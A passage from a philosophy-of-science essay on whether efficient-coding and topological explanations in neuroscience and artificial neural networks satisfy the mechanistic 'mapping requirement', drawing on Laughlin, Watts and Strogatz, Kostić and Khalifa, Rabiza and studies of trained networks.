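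*Varieties of Difference-Makers* points out a complication. Showing that a code is optimal requires working out how other codes would perform, and those other codes are possible. Engineers do build purely digital computers, for example. The paper answers that these comparisons are non-causal because the mathematical principles they rely on are non-causal. Barberis reaches a similar conclusion more directly, by arguing that a trade-off is not an event or a property that could act on a neuron.

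Neither argument shows that the whole explanation is non-causal. The fly's response curve depends causally on the contrasts in its surroundings, which affected the evolution or development of its eye. Four levels can carry at most 2 bits, a mathematical fact that nothing in the fly's history could have changed. Laughlin's explanation uses both the causal dependence and the mathematical limit. Daugman's similarly combines a contingent fact, V1's need for information about spatial frequency, with a mathematical one, the limit of 1/(4π).

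### What mechanisms can explain as well

Kaplan argued in 2017 that multiple realization does not threaten mechanistic explanation, because a mechanistic explanation need not apply to every system that performs a computation. If the fly's smell system and the cat's visual cortex normalize by different means, each has its own mechanistic explanation. Other mechanists doubt that systems with different mechanisms perform the same computation at all. Wajnerman Paz points out that if they are right, there is no widespread computation to explain.

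This doubt has some support within V1 itself. *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1 microcircuits* reports that normalization differs in scale, tuning and timing between cortical layers. Yet in every layer a cell's response is scaled by the activity of others, and that similarity needs an explanation even if "normalization" is a loose name for several operations. Kaplan's separate explanations do not provide one, for the reason Batterman gave about rainbows.

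Wajnerman Paz agrees that no single mechanism explains why normalization is so widespread, but denies that efficient coding explains it either. Carandini and Heeger list at least six purposes that normalization serves in different systems. It makes the retina sensitive to small changes over a huge range of brightness, and lets a fly recognise a smell at any concentration. In other systems it helps to read out the direction of motion from many cells, makes stimuli easier to tell apart, selects the strongest of several inputs, or removes redundancy from signals about natural images. Wajnerman Paz argues that this variety rules out a unified explanation by purpose if having many mechanisms rules out a unified mechanistic one.

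This is a strong objection to the claim that one shared need explains the pattern. It is less damaging to the weaker claim that normalization is common because it is useful for many different tasks. But defenders of that claim have to show, for each system, that it has a particular need and that normalization meets it.

Wajnerman Paz thinks that both approaches succeed if we ask only why one brain area normalizes, but adds that the efficient coding explanation contains a mechanistic one. It has to establish that the area actually uses the optimal strategy, which means explaining how the area performs its task. For cross-orientation suppression in V1, the normalization equation explains this because it includes the suppression from other cells that makes a difference and omits details that don't. On this view, every explanation in the field is at least partly mechanistic.

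The point about V1 is plausible, and researchers can estimate which cells contribute to the normalisation pool. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* fitted a version of the model to recordings from macaques. The fit indicated that, within the receptive field, features suppress one another more when their orientations are similar. This is a claim about organisation, but a fitted model is only indirect evidence for it.

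The generalization is less convincing. To learn that a simple cell has a Gabor-shaped receptive field, a researcher only needs to record its responses to light. Those recordings establish the fact to be explained but, by the mechanists' own standards, do not reveal the mechanism. Wajnerman Paz also treats analyses as mechanistic when they find which pattern of spikes across many cells carries information about a stimulus. These analyses refer to parts, but they show what an observer could infer from the cells' activity and may not explain how the cells come to fire in that pattern.

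Fuentes (2023), in *Efficient Mechanisms*, tries to bring the two approaches together by treating efficiency as part of a mechanism's function. On this account, an efficient mechanism regularly performs a task that the larger system needs, using a strategy that makes the best use of its resources, gives the best performance, or strikes the best balance between them. The constitutive explanation shows how the mechanism performs the task, and the optimality explanation shows why it does so that way. A computer built from vacuum tubes is a computing mechanism but not an efficient one, because transistors do the same work faster and with less energy.

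This is a sensible way to combine the two, but it does not bring efficiency under the mapping requirement. "Bits per unit of energy" measures how well a mechanism performs and does not name one of its parts or activities. If a model explains a code by showing that the code maximises this quantity, that portion of the explanation does not get its force from the correspondence between the model's variables and the mechanism's parts. A mechanist who accepts Fuentes's proposal still calls the whole explanation "mechanistic" but accepts that some of its explanatory power does not come from that correspondence.

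### Choosing the goal after seeing the code

Efficient coding explanations have a weakness whatever one thinks of mechanisms. A researcher who already knows how neurons respond can look for a quantity that this response optimises. Fuentes reports that when a strategy does not seem optimal, neuroscientists often revise their view of what the system is for. Sometimes they are right, since a poor pump may turn out to be a good filter. But if every mismatch led to a new function, no recording could be evidence against the claim that the brain is efficient.

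Normalization carries this risk. In addition to the six benefits above, *Hierarchical neural circuit theory* credits it with keeping networks stable, and *Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules* finds that it would allow very simple decision rules to perform almost optimally. Suppose that each of eight proposed goals independently had a 10% chance of favouring normalization by luck. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, so the fact that normalization is good for something is weak evidence. A researcher should say what a particular area needs before checking whether normalization would provide it.

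Daugman's explanation of receptive fields is also vulnerable, because vision scientists already knew roughly what the fields looked like when they noticed that Gabor functions were optimal. A different measure of uncertainty can also favour a different function. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field provided a more independent test. They searched for a code that could reconstruct patches of natural images with only a few active units at a time, and the units developed striped, localised fields like those of simple cells. The following year Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski obtained similar fields by making the units' responses as independent as possible. These results support the idea that V1's code suits natural images, but they do not show which quantity it optimises, just as response times alone do not show whether a search is serial or parallel. There is less room for choice with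 an artificial network, because its designers wrote down the quantity that training reduces. Researchers have used the training task to predict errors that language models make.

It helps if the calculation also predicts what will happen in new conditions. In 1982 Mandyam Srinivasan, Laughlin and Andreas Dubs considered why many cells early in the visual pathway subtract the light around a point from the light at that point. Neighbouring points in a scene tend to be about equally bright, so a cell can save much of its limited range by signalling only how far the centre differs from what its surroundings would lead one to expect. Suppose that brightness has a variance of 1 and that two neighbouring points have a correlation of 0.9. The best prediction of one is then 0.9 times the other (measuring both from their average), and the variance left to signal is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. In dim light, the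 random arrival of photons adds noise. If the noise in the neighbour's signal has variance N, the best weight is

0.9/(1 + N)

When the noise is as large as the signal, the weight falls from 0.9 to 0.45. Averaging over more neighbours also becomes worthwhile, because their noise partly cancels. The subtraction should therefore become weaker and more spread out as the light fades, and Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs found this in the fly's eye. A mechanist can reasonably take the weight to represent the strength of inhibition between neighbouring cells. But the calculation explains why inhibition should weaken in dim light without identifying any synapse or transmitter.

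## Measurements of how a network is wired

Efficient coding explanations can leave out the connections between neurons, but other explanations in neuroscience depend almost entirely on them. Researchers record which cells or brain regions are connected, ignore most other details about each one, and derive facts about the whole system from the pattern of connections. Philosophers call these topological explanations. They are hard to classify under the mapping requirement because a wiring diagram shows parts, but the explanatory property may not belong to any particular part.

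### Small worlds

A network consists of nodes and the edges that join them. In a map of a nervous system, the nodes might be neurons and the edges synapses. The path length between two nodes is the smallest number of edges needed to get from one to the other, and a network's characteristic path length is the average over all pairs of nodes. A node's clustering coefficient is the fraction of pairs of its neighbours that are themselves joined by an edge. For example, a neuron with four neighbours has six such pairs, and if three of them are joined, its coefficient is 0.5. The network's clustering coefficient is the average over its nodes.

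In 1998 Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz studied networks that lie between perfect order and randomness. If 1,000 people stand in a circle and each knows the five nearest people on either side, a message to someone directly opposite takes 100 steps, because it has to travel 500 places and can move at most five at a time. The average over all pairs is about 50 steps. Clustering is high: 30 of the 45 pairs among anyone's neighbours know each other, a coefficient of 0.67. If each person instead knows about ten people picked at random, a message can reach about 10 people in one step, 100 in two and 1,000 in three, so the average path is only about 3 steps. But two people with a common acquaintance hardly ever know each other, and the coefficient drops to 0.01.

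Watts and Strogatz began with the circle and moved some of its edges to random places. Moving 1% of them (50 out of 5,000) cuts the average path length from 50 to roughly 10, because each new edge is a shortcut for everyone near either end of it. Clustering barely changes, because three mutual acquaintances remain so unless one of their three edges moves, and about 97% (0.99³) of such triangles keep all three. Watts and Strogatz called networks with short paths and high clustering "small-world" networks, and found three real examples.

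| Network | Nodes | Average path | Average path if random | Clustering | Clustering if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | 282 | 2.65 | 2.25 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Power grid of the western United States | 4,941 | 18.7 | 12.4 | 0.080 | 0.005 |
| Film actors who have worked together | 225,226 | 3.65 | 2.99 | 0.79 | 0.00027 |

The worm's neurons have 14 neighbours each on average. If they formed a regular ring, the average path would be about 282/(2 × 14), or 10 steps. Watts and Strogatz counted two neurons as connected if they shared a synapse or a gap junction, which is a direct electrical contact. They treated every connection as two-way and all neurons as alike, and admitted that this was crude. They studied the effects of small-world wiring by simulating an infectious disease on their artificial networks, but did not measure how signals spread in the worm.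 In the simulations, a few shortcuts allowed a much less infectious disease to reach half the population, and the time a highly infectious disease took to reach everybody fell in much the same way as the path length.

### Whatever the nodes are

Huneman (2010), in *Topological explanations and robustness in biological sciences*, argued that topological explanations differ from mechanistic ones because they derive a system's behaviour mathematically from a topological property, without referring to the system's causal interactions. His main example is the stability of ecosystems, where the nodes are species and an edge means one species eats another.

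In a star network of 25 nodes, one hub is joined to each of the other 24, so no two nodes are more than two steps apart. In a five-by-five grid, which also has 25 nodes, opposite corners are eight steps apart. If we remove a node at random from the star, there is a 24 in 25 chance that the rest stay connected, but removing the hub isolates all of them. The grid stays connected after the loss of any single node. We can derive these facts without knowing how the nodes work, and they hold whether the nodes are computers, species or neurons.

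But inferring a network's behaviour from its connections requires an assumption about what its nodes do. A disease can pass through a single contact, but many neurons fire only when several inputs arrive close together, and people often take up a risky new habit only after several friends have. In 2007 Damon Centola and Michael Macy showed that random shortcuts can slow or stop spread that depends on several contacts, because a long-range edge exposes a person to only one example, while a tight cluster provides several. So the same small-world wiring can speed up one process and slow another. We can keep Huneman's claim by restricting it to systems whose nodes pass things on by the same rule, but then the explanation includes some information about what the nodes do.

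### Four conditions

Daniel Kostić has developed a more exact account, which Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, extends to artificial networks. On this account, the fact that *a* has property F topologically explains why *b* has property G (*a* and *b* are often the same system) when four conditions hold:

1. *a* does have F, and F is a topological property.
2. *b* does have G, and G is an empirical property.
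3. If *a* had had a different property F′ in place of F, *b* would have had G′ in place of G.
4. *a*'s having F answers the question of why *b* has G.

In *Decoupling Topological Explanations from Mechanisms*, Kostić and Khalifa apply a schema closely related to this one to the worm. Its nervous system is a small-world network and passes information efficiently, and it would have done so less efficiently if it had been regular or random. Kostić's version would add that the wiring answers the question someone is asking, such as why signals travel so quickly through such a clustered network.

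The third condition is only partly convincing here. The comparison with a regular network is sound, at least if signals spread like a disease. But a random network of the same size has shorter average paths than the worm's network (2.25 steps against 2.65), and in Watts and Strogatz's simulations the disease spread at least as fast through random networks. Kostić and Khalifa reply, in effect, that signals travel more slowly within neighbourhoods in a random network, but they give no measurement showing that this outweighs the shorter paths.

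The second condition also needs care, because one of the papers that Kostić and Khalifa cite for the worm's efficiency, by Vito Latora and Massimo Marchiori, calculates efficiency from the path lengths themselves. Efficiency calculated this way must depend on path length, so the explanation comes close to explaining a phenomenon by itself. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure the spread of signals separately, perhaps by timing how long a touch on the tail takes to affect neurons in the head.

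Kostić and Khalifa grant that the worm case is mechanistic as well as topological. The nodes are neurons, the edges are physical connections between them, and the arrangement of these parts is responsible for what the whole nervous system does.

### Networks of correlations

In many studies of the human brain, researchers divide a scan into small cubes or place electrodes on the scalp, record activity at each, and draw an edge between two places whose activity rises and falls together. They call the result functional connectivity, as opposed to anatomical connectivity, where edges are physical connections. In *The Explanatory Power of Network Models*, Craver (2016) argues that whether a network model explains depends on what is being explained, what the model's nodes and edges stand for, and which relations we count as explanatory.

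Craver thinks both the nodes and the edges of a typical correlation network fail the mapping requirement. The cubes are convenient units of measurement and need not match working parts, and a correlation between two places does not mean that either affects the other. Such a network can be good evidence about how the brain is organised, and that organisation may explain what the brain does, but Craver thinks the network itself explains this no better than a barometer explains a storm. Some of the network's measured properties also depend on the method. If a researcher halved the width of the cubes, there would be eight times as many nodes and probably a different average path length, even though the brain was the same.

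Robert Helling, George Petkov and Stiliyan Kalitzin recorded from epilepsy patients who were starting or reducing a drug. They found that the average correlation between electrodes fell in patients who responded well and rose in those who responded badly. It may be true that if a patient's average correlation had fallen, a seizure would have been less likely, but only in the sense that if the barometer had risen, the weather would have been better. A drug that calms the tissue might reduce both the correlation and the risk of seizures, without either affecting the other.

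In 2021 Kostić and Khalifa treated this study as a successful topological explanation. They pointed to a computer model in which the correlation and the risk of seizures stayed linked whether Helling and his colleagues changed the strength of the connections or a property of the local tissue. They concluded that the explanation does not depend on the anatomy. The model doesn't show this, because the link would also persist if each change affected both the correlation and the risk of seizures, even if the correlation itself had no effect on the risk.

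Kostić and Khalifa give a better reply in *Decoupling*. They suggest that defenders of topological explanation could agree with Craver about correlation networks and add the condition that nodes must stand for real entities or activities, and edges for real interactions. This deals with the barometer example, but it also restores much of the mapping requirement. Kostić and Khalifa still deny that every topological explanation that meets this condition is mechanistic.

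### Connections in the macaque cortex

Their example is a study of macaques by Yusuke Adachi and colleagues (2011). Some areas of the cortex have correlated activity although no nerve fibres join them directly. Two such areas may still be linked through a third, which can relay signals from one to the other, send signals to both or receive signals from both. Adachi and colleagues wanted to explain how much these indirect links contribute to correlations across 39 areas. They simulated activity on thousands of random networks. Some matched the macaque network in clustering or in how far it divides into modules, and some matched it in how often each pattern of connections among three areas occurs. The networks that matched on three-area patterns came much closer to the real contribution than the others.

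Kostić and Khalifa argue that this explanation is not mechanistic, because it uses a property of the whole network to explain what pairs of areas within it do, while constitutive mechanistic explanations explain a whole by its parts. They add that, according to the model, altering only three-area patterns that have no causal connection to the pairs would still change the result. Two areas also often have correlated activity when all they share is a target, and the target cannot cause the correlation because its activity is an effect of theirs.

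A mechanist can reply that, in a cortex of 39 heavily interconnected areas, it is hard to see which three would have no causal route to a given pair. Two areas that send signals to the same target may be correlated because of longer routes elsewhere in the network, and the frequency of three-area patterns would affect the number of such routes. The mechanist can also answer the point about levels, since Kostić and Khalifa allow that both quantities may be properties of the whole cortex. If both are, the explanation does not run from whole to part.

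Even if Kostić and Khalifa are right that the explanation isn't mechanistic in their sense, the macaque study is a poor counterexample to the mapping requirement. Kaplan and Craver let variables correspond to organisational features as well as to parts. The frequency of three-area patterns is such a feature, and the areas and fibres behind it are real. Kostić and Khalifa object that if "organisation" simply means topology, the mechanist has conceded that topology can explain. They are right, but this concession does very little damage to the mechanist's position.

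### The bridges of Königsberg

Craver's remaining objection is that an account of topological explanation must explain why the wiring explains the behaviour and not the other way round. He and Povich illustrate it with a puzzle from Königsberg, which in 1736 had seven bridges joining four areas of land. Nobody could find a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once, and Leonhard Euler explained why. Each time a walker passes through an area, she uses two bridges, one to arrive and one to leave, so only the areas where she starts and finishes can have an odd number of bridges. In Königsberg all four areas had an odd number, one with five bridges and the others with three each, so the walk was impossible.

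Bombing and rebuilding have since changed the bridges, and a suitable walk is now possible in the city, today's Kaliningrad. By Euler's theorem, no more than two of the areas therefore have an odd number of bridges. This deduction is valid and supports a counterfactual, that if no such walk were possible, more than two areas would have an odd number, but the possibility of the walk does not explain the number of bridges. Povich (2017), in *Model and World*, complains that philosophers who rely on counterfactuals do not say which ones are explanatory. He thinks something in the world has to settle this, as the height of a flagpole determines the length of its shadow. In Königsberg, blowing up a bridge could make a walk possible, but no one could change the bridges by first making a walk possible.

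Kostić and Khalifa answered in 2021 that the four conditions already exclude most reversals. The reversal of the epilepsy explanation would cite the risk of seizures, which is not a topological property. They argue that in the macaque case the counterfactual holds in only one direction. In the remaining cases, like Königsberg, context determines whether the reversal is relevant. Someone who asks why two areas of Kaliningrad have an odd number of bridges expects to hear about town planning and would not be satisfied by a theorem. If an unusual context did make the reversal relevant, Kostić and Khalifa would accept it as a technically correct but bad explanation.

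Their first answer shows only that the reversal is not a *topological* explanation. It could still be an explanation of another kind, and experiments would have to determine whether a brain becomes more synchronised because it is prone to seizures. The second answer depends on how we learn that the counterfactual holds in one direction. Adachi and colleagues varied the wiring of their simulated networks and observed the activity, but did not vary the activity and observe the wiring. In *Decoupling*, Kostić and Khalifa admit that the statistics alone might support both directions, so they presume that anatomy explains correlation, partly because it is easier to imagine intervening on anatomy. This is sensible, but it relies on the kind of dependence in the world that they had said was unnecessary. Similarly, the person asking about Kaliningrad wants to hear about town planners because they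 cause bridges to exist.

### Epidemics and causal topology

Charles Rathkopf defends network explanations on different grounds. Biologists can often study a system by taking it apart, because what happens within each part depends only weakly on the others. Rathkopf thinks network models are especially useful when the parts affect each other too much for this to work. His main example is the spread of disease through human contacts. Most people's acquaintances know one another, which tends to trap a disease in closed loops, but a few long-range contacts shorten the paths between people, so epidemics can still spread quickly. He argues that because this explanation accounts for a general feature of epidemics, it should leave out the details of particular ones.

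Craver's objections do little to weaken this example, because the edges are opportunities for infection, not correlations. The direction is also clear, because if a government closed the airports and changed nothing else, the disease would have fewer routes. If the bacteria were in the water supply, as Rathkopf notes, contacts would matter much less. The example does little to weaken the mapping requirement either, since a contact network's nodes are people and its edges show how they can infect each other. Rathkopf's argument does count against mechanists who insist, as Silberstein wants them to, that one must be able to study the parts separately, but those with a more permissive idea of a mechanism can accept everything he says about epidemics.

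Epidemics are plainly causal, but philosophers often cite topological explanation as a clear example of non-causal explanation, because topology contains no information about time. Ross (2020), in *Distinguishing topological and causal explanation*, argues that the distinction is less clear. Some explanations cite the pattern in which a system's causes are connected, which she calls causal topology, and so are both topological and causal. The explanation in the macaque study seems to be one of them. Kostić and Khalifa deny that it is causal, on the grounds that the frequency of three-area patterns does not come before the correlations it explains, but the animals' nerve fibres were in place long before anyone recorded their brain activity.

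Ross's mixed category handles Craver's objections better than the alternatives. It excludes correlation networks because their edges are not causal, and it makes the direction of explanation follow the direction of causation. But it gives up much of what Huneman wanted, because topology no longer explains independently of causes. In the Königsberg example, the number of bridges has ordinary causes and effects, but Euler's theorem still contributes something non-causal, since no intervention could make it possible to cross every bridge exactly once while four land areas each have an odd number of bridges.

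### What a wiring diagram can show by itself

Researchers cannot rewire a human brain to test whether the wiring makes a difference, so they have to rely on other evidence. In such cases, Rabiza would accept several independent lines of evidence, simulation, reasoning about functions or causes, or a mathematical proof that the outcome could not have been otherwise. A correlation between wiring and behaviour is not enough, because brains that differ in path length usually differ in other ways too.

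A wiring diagram is better evidence of which signals cannot pass between neurons than of which signals do. If the shortest route between two neurons has three connections, a signal needs at least three steps to pass between them through synapses, and if there is no route, no signal can pass that way at all. This holds whatever the neurons do, as long as the diagram includes every connection and its direction. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded the responses of others, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses differed from the predictions of models based on the anatomy, partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they are not connected to. The diagram does not include these routes.

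Predictions from wiring can still be right, and the worm is one of the few animals whose wiring researchers can change to test them. In 2017 Gang Yan and colleagues used the worm's wiring diagram to calculate which neurons it needs to control its muscles. They predicted that PDB, a neuron with no known function, would affect movement, and that only some cells within one class of motor neurons would matter individually. When they killed single neurons with a laser, the results matched the predictions. This is much stronger evidence than a small-world measurement, although killing a neuron removes a part as well as its connections. A cleaner test would add or move a connection and leave the neurons alive. Ithai Rabinowitch and colleagues did this on a small scale in 2014. They gave two of the worm's salt-sensing neurons an electrical connection that they normally lack, and the worm responded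 differently to salt. To test the claim about small worlds, researchers would have to move enough connections to change the average path length through the whole nervous system, and then measure how fast signals spread.

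## Experiments on artificial networks that explain without naming parts

Rewiring a worm's nervous system is difficult, but a researcher can change an artificial network's wiring, size, training data or any single weight in seconds, then retrain it. When an explanation of the network's behaviour doesn't name parts, we can therefore ask for a direct test, in which researchers vary the supposed cause, keep everything else the same and see whether the behaviour changes. Some of these explanations appeal to shape, others to the training task or scale, and not all of them have been tested this way.

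### Cutting a line in one place

Rabiza argues that topological explanations suit large networks because each unit depends on so many others that researchers may never understand the whole by taking it apart. His simplest example comes from Christopher Olah's 2014 essay *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, in which a network has to distinguish two classes of points on a line. Class A runs from −1/3 to 1/3, and class B lies on both sides of it, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1.

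Suppose that each layer has only one unit, which computes

h = s(wx + b)

where training sets the numbers w and b, and s is a smooth function that always increases. As x moves from left to right, h rises steadily if w is positive and falls steadily if w is negative. The next layer does the same to h, so its output also rises or falls steadily. The final output therefore crosses any threshold at most once, which means that the network can cut the line in only one place. Separating A from B takes two cuts, so the network fails however many layers it has and whatever its weights are.

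Two units in one layer are enough to separate A from B. Let s be the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^−z), and let the units compute s(20(x + 1/2)) and s(20(x − 1/2)). The first unit switches on near x = −1/2 and the second near x = 1/2. The first output minus the second is about 1 at the centre of A, 0.97 at its edges, and 0.03 at the inner edges of B, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the classes.

Rabiza fits this into Kostić's schema in four steps: the network has one hidden unit, it fails to classify the data, it would have succeeded with two or more, and citing the number of units answers the question of why it failed. The third step should say "could have succeeded", because training might not find suitable weights. No experiment is needed, however, to establish that one unit is too few.

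He then generalises that no network can classify n-dimensional data without n + 1 hidden units. This is plausible only for data like his, in which one class surrounds the other. Olah claims that his two-dimensional example, a disc inside a ring, requires a layer of at least three units. But if a flat boundary separates the classes, such as a straight line in two dimensions, one unit is enough in any number of dimensions. The number of units needed also depends on the function s. A single unit that computed x² could separate A from B, because x² is at most 1/9 in A and at least 4/9 in B.

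*Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) shows that, for certain activation functions, a network with no layer wider than its input assigns each class a single connected region. With one-dimensional input, such a network cannot assign both ends of the line to class B and the middle to class A. The restriction is weaker with two-dimensional input, because the network can join two patches of one class by a thin corridor through areas without data.

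A mechanist can accept the example of the line, because the number of units in a layer is a fact about parts and their organisation. Rabiza himself says that topology and causal structure coincide in such a small network. But the mathematics also proves that the weights and the number of layers make no difference, which a list of parts would not show.

### Linked rings

Ren and Lim (2026) extend and test this reasoning in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*. They consider two rings that pass through each other like links in a chain, with the points on each ring forming a separate class. They prove that a network with three units per layer cannot separate the rings if its activation function (the s above) never changes direction.

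The proof uses the linking number, which counts how many times one closed curve winds through another. It is 1 for these rings, ignoring sign, and 0 for unlinked rings. To classify the points, the last layer has to separate the rings with a plane. Rings on opposite sides of a plane have a linking number of 0, because each could shrink to a point on its own side without touching the other. The earlier layers therefore have to unlink the rings.

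Each layer first stretches, rotates and shifts the space. If this step is reversible, it cannot pull one ring through the other. If it flattens the space, the linked rings must cross, and no later layer can separate two points that have landed in the same place. The activation function then acts on each coordinate separately. If it always preserves the order of two values, every point can slide in a straight line to its new position without the rings passing through each other. A function that always decreases only adds a reflection. So the rings stay linked through any number of layers.

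A network can separate the rings by folding the space. A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, lets a network compute |x| as x + 2 max(0, −x), which folds the negative half of an axis onto the positive half. Activation functions that dip before they rise can also fold the space, as can attention, the operation language models use to combine information from different words. A fourth unit per layer also makes it possible to separate the rings, because it adds an extra dimension.

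Ren and Lim also trained networks on linked rings and linked spheres, and report that the networks that could not fold reached a ceiling in accuracy. This is a real test because they could change the architecture while keeping the width constant. The proof also meets Batterman and Rice's demand to show that details are irrelevant, since it covers every choice of weights and every depth.

Their evidence from photographs is weaker. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, networks that could not fold tended to do worse on pairs of classes that were more strongly linked. Ren and Lim estimated the linking from samples and did not vary it, so strongly linked classes may be hard to separate for some other reason. They also point out that extra dimensions can undo almost any tangle. The layers of large language models are thousands of units wide, so linking may seldom limit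 them.

### Ten thousand random networks

Another of Rabiza's examples is a study of network wiring, *Structural Analysis of Sparse Neural Networks* (Stier and Granitzer, 2019). Stier and Granitzer generated 10,000 random graphs with 50 to 500 nodes and between 97 and 4,365 edges. About half were small-world graphs of the kind Watts and Strogatz studied, and the rest had a few nodes with very many connections. They gave every edge a direction, placed each graph between an input and an output layer, and trained the resulting network to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They tried to predict each network's accuracy from measurements of its graph.

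One of these measurements was the variance in eccentricity. A node's eccentricity is the number of steps to the node farthest from it. In a chain of five nodes, the eccentricities are 4, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the variance is 0.56. In a ring of five, they are all 2, so the variance is 0. More accurate networks tended to have a higher variance, and Rabiza suggests that the higher variance explains their accuracy. He reasons that short paths make a network easier to train while long ones allow more elaborate processing, and points to successful designs that combine the two.

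The study itself supports a different explanation much better. Stier and Granitzer's best method of prediction accounted for 97.1% of the variation in accuracy when it used every measurement, and 96.6% when it used only the numbers of nodes, edges, sources (nodes with no incoming edge) and sinks (nodes with no outgoing edge). The measures of shape together therefore added half a percentage point. In the full prediction, the number of sinks received 91% of the importance and the variance in eccentricity received 0.2%. *Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) likewise finds that the numbers of nodes and sinks predict accuracy best, and attributes this to their direct relation to the number of adjustable weights.

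Sinks may also matter for a simpler reason. The output layer receives its signals from the end of the graph, so a network with very few sinks may have to distinguish ten digits using only one or two numbers. The example of the line has a similar difficulty.

Without the four counts, the remaining measurements still accounted for 93% of the variation, but this is probably largely because they reflect the counts. Stier and Granitzer varied the wiring, but they changed all its properties at once. Testing Rabiza's suggestion would require networks with the same numbers of nodes, edges, sources and sinks but different eccentricities.

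### A circle of edge detectors

The next study came closer to changing only the supposed cause. Many networks that process images begin by sliding small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. A three-by-three filter has nine weights, so we can treat it as a point in a nine-dimensional space. Some filters detect edges. If the weight at column x and row y is proportional to

x cos θ + y sin θ

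with x and y each running from −1 to 1, the filter responds to a change from dark to light in the direction θ. Turning θ through 360° brings the filter back to where it started, so the edge detectors for all directions form a loop in the nine-dimensional space.

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018), in *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, trained 100 networks on MNIST and collected the 6,400 filters from their first layers. The 1,920 filters in the most crowded parts of the filter space formed a loop. They then trained more networks on MNIST and tested them on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. Networks whose first-layer filters they had fixed to an ideal version of the loop classified 28% of the house numbers correctly, compared with 12% for networks with fixed random filters and 11% for networks free to learn their own. Each figure is the average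 of three runs, and guessing among ten digits would give about 10%.

Rabiza considers this some of the clearest evidence in the field, because the experimenters imposed the loop and accuracy improved. He takes it to show that the loop is sufficient for better generalisation, although nobody tested the effect of removing one. But networks of this design learn much the same loop when trained freely on MNIST, and those networks scored 11%, so having roughly the right loop is not enough. The ideal filters may have helped because they were evenly spaced, because they were cleaner edge detectors, or because they could not adapt to peculiarities of MNIST. We can't tell which from the random filters, because they differed from the ideal ones in both what they detected and how they were arranged. A better comparison would use equally clean edge detectors that cover only a few directions.

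The loop is also less universal than Rabiza's summary suggests. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson found no significant loop in the first layer of networks that reached about 77% accuracy on greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures, although one appeared in the second layer. Still, when they supplied the responses of the loop's filters as extra input, training became about twice as fast on MNIST and 3.5 times as fast on pictures of house numbers.

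### Predicting test accuracy without a test

Engineers normally measure how well a network copes with new pictures by testing it on pictures set aside before training. Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues (2020), in *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set*, tried to estimate this from the network's activity on its training pictures. They calculated how strongly the activity of each pair of units was correlated, and treated highly correlated units as close together. Then they joined every pair of units closer than a distance ε and gradually increased ε.

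As ε grows, loops appear and later fill in. Suppose that four units form a square, with neighbours at a distance of 0.3 and opposite corners at 0.5. When ε reaches 0.3, the four sides form a loop. When it reaches 0.5, the diagonals divide the square into triangles, which count as solid, and the loop disappears. It has lasted for 0.2, and the midpoint of its life is 0.4. Corneanu and colleagues averaged these two numbers over all the loops in a network, calling the averages λ and μ, and estimated the gap between training and test performance as

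gap = c₁λ + c₂μ + c₃

They chose the constants to fit networks whose gaps they already knew. According to Rabiza, this method predicts test accuracy with errors of 4.6% to 8.45%.

That is impressive for a method that uses no test pictures once the constants are known, but it is evidence only of correlation. The edges stand for correlated activity, as in Craver's example of brain networks, and nobody changed the loops to see whether the gap would also change. Overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples, might widen the gap and alter the correlations without either affecting the other. An engineer could still use λ and μ to decide when to stop training. More recent tools also do not change the supposed cause. HOLE, by Athreya and Rosen (2025), displays the shape of a network's activity in a set of linked charts, which may suggest an explanation but cannot test one.

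Rabiza recognises this problem and concludes that many such studies offer only "candidate explanations", because they report a correlation without showing that the topological property makes a difference. In one study, online posts about atheism and religion overlapped in a map of a network's predictions, and the network often confused them, but nobody altered the overlap to see what would happen. He adds in their defence that it is hard to change one topological property without changing others. This is true, and it makes the choice of comparison especially important.

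Some of his cases do involve interventions. A graph neural network takes a network as its input, such as a map of friendships, and might predict from it that someone will play basketball. A program by Ana Lucic and colleagues looks for the fewest connections whose removal changes the prediction, and confirms the change by running the model again without them. This shows that the prediction depends on those connections, but they are part of the input, so the explanation is etiological and the mapping requirement does not apply to it.

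### Errors that follow from the training task

A language model is first trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a large collection of text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues argued that many of its errors can be predicted from this task alone. They predicted that a model will do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference.

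One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". The steps for decoding are the same whatever the message says. But when McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4, it decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and only 13% when the answer was improbable. GPT-4 was also far worse at shifts that rarely appear on the internet than at the common shift of 13.

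Bayes' rule gives a simple account of this. Suppose the letters of a message favour the correct answer over a similar but wrong one by 50 to 1. The correct answer is ahead by 10 to 1 if the wrong answer is 5 times as common in ordinary text, but if the wrong answer is 500 times as common, the wrong answer is ahead by 10 to 1 and the model will probably choose it.

The argument assumes that the letters leave some doubt about the answer. A shift cipher has only one solution once the shift is known, so a perfect decoder would ignore how common the answer is. The explanation therefore depends on the model handling individual letters unreliably, which is a fact about its internal processing. We don't need to know which parts are responsible, but the training task alone does not explain the errors.

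McCoy and colleagues varied the probability of the answer, but improbable sentences may differ from probable ones in other ways, such as containing words that the model splits into more tokens. In 2024 Akshara Prabhakar, Thomas Griffiths and McCoy used only seven-letter words that GPT-4 splits into two tokens, and asked it to work step by step. Its accuracy still ranged from 26% for improbable words to 70% for probable ones, which makes it much more likely that probability itself matters.

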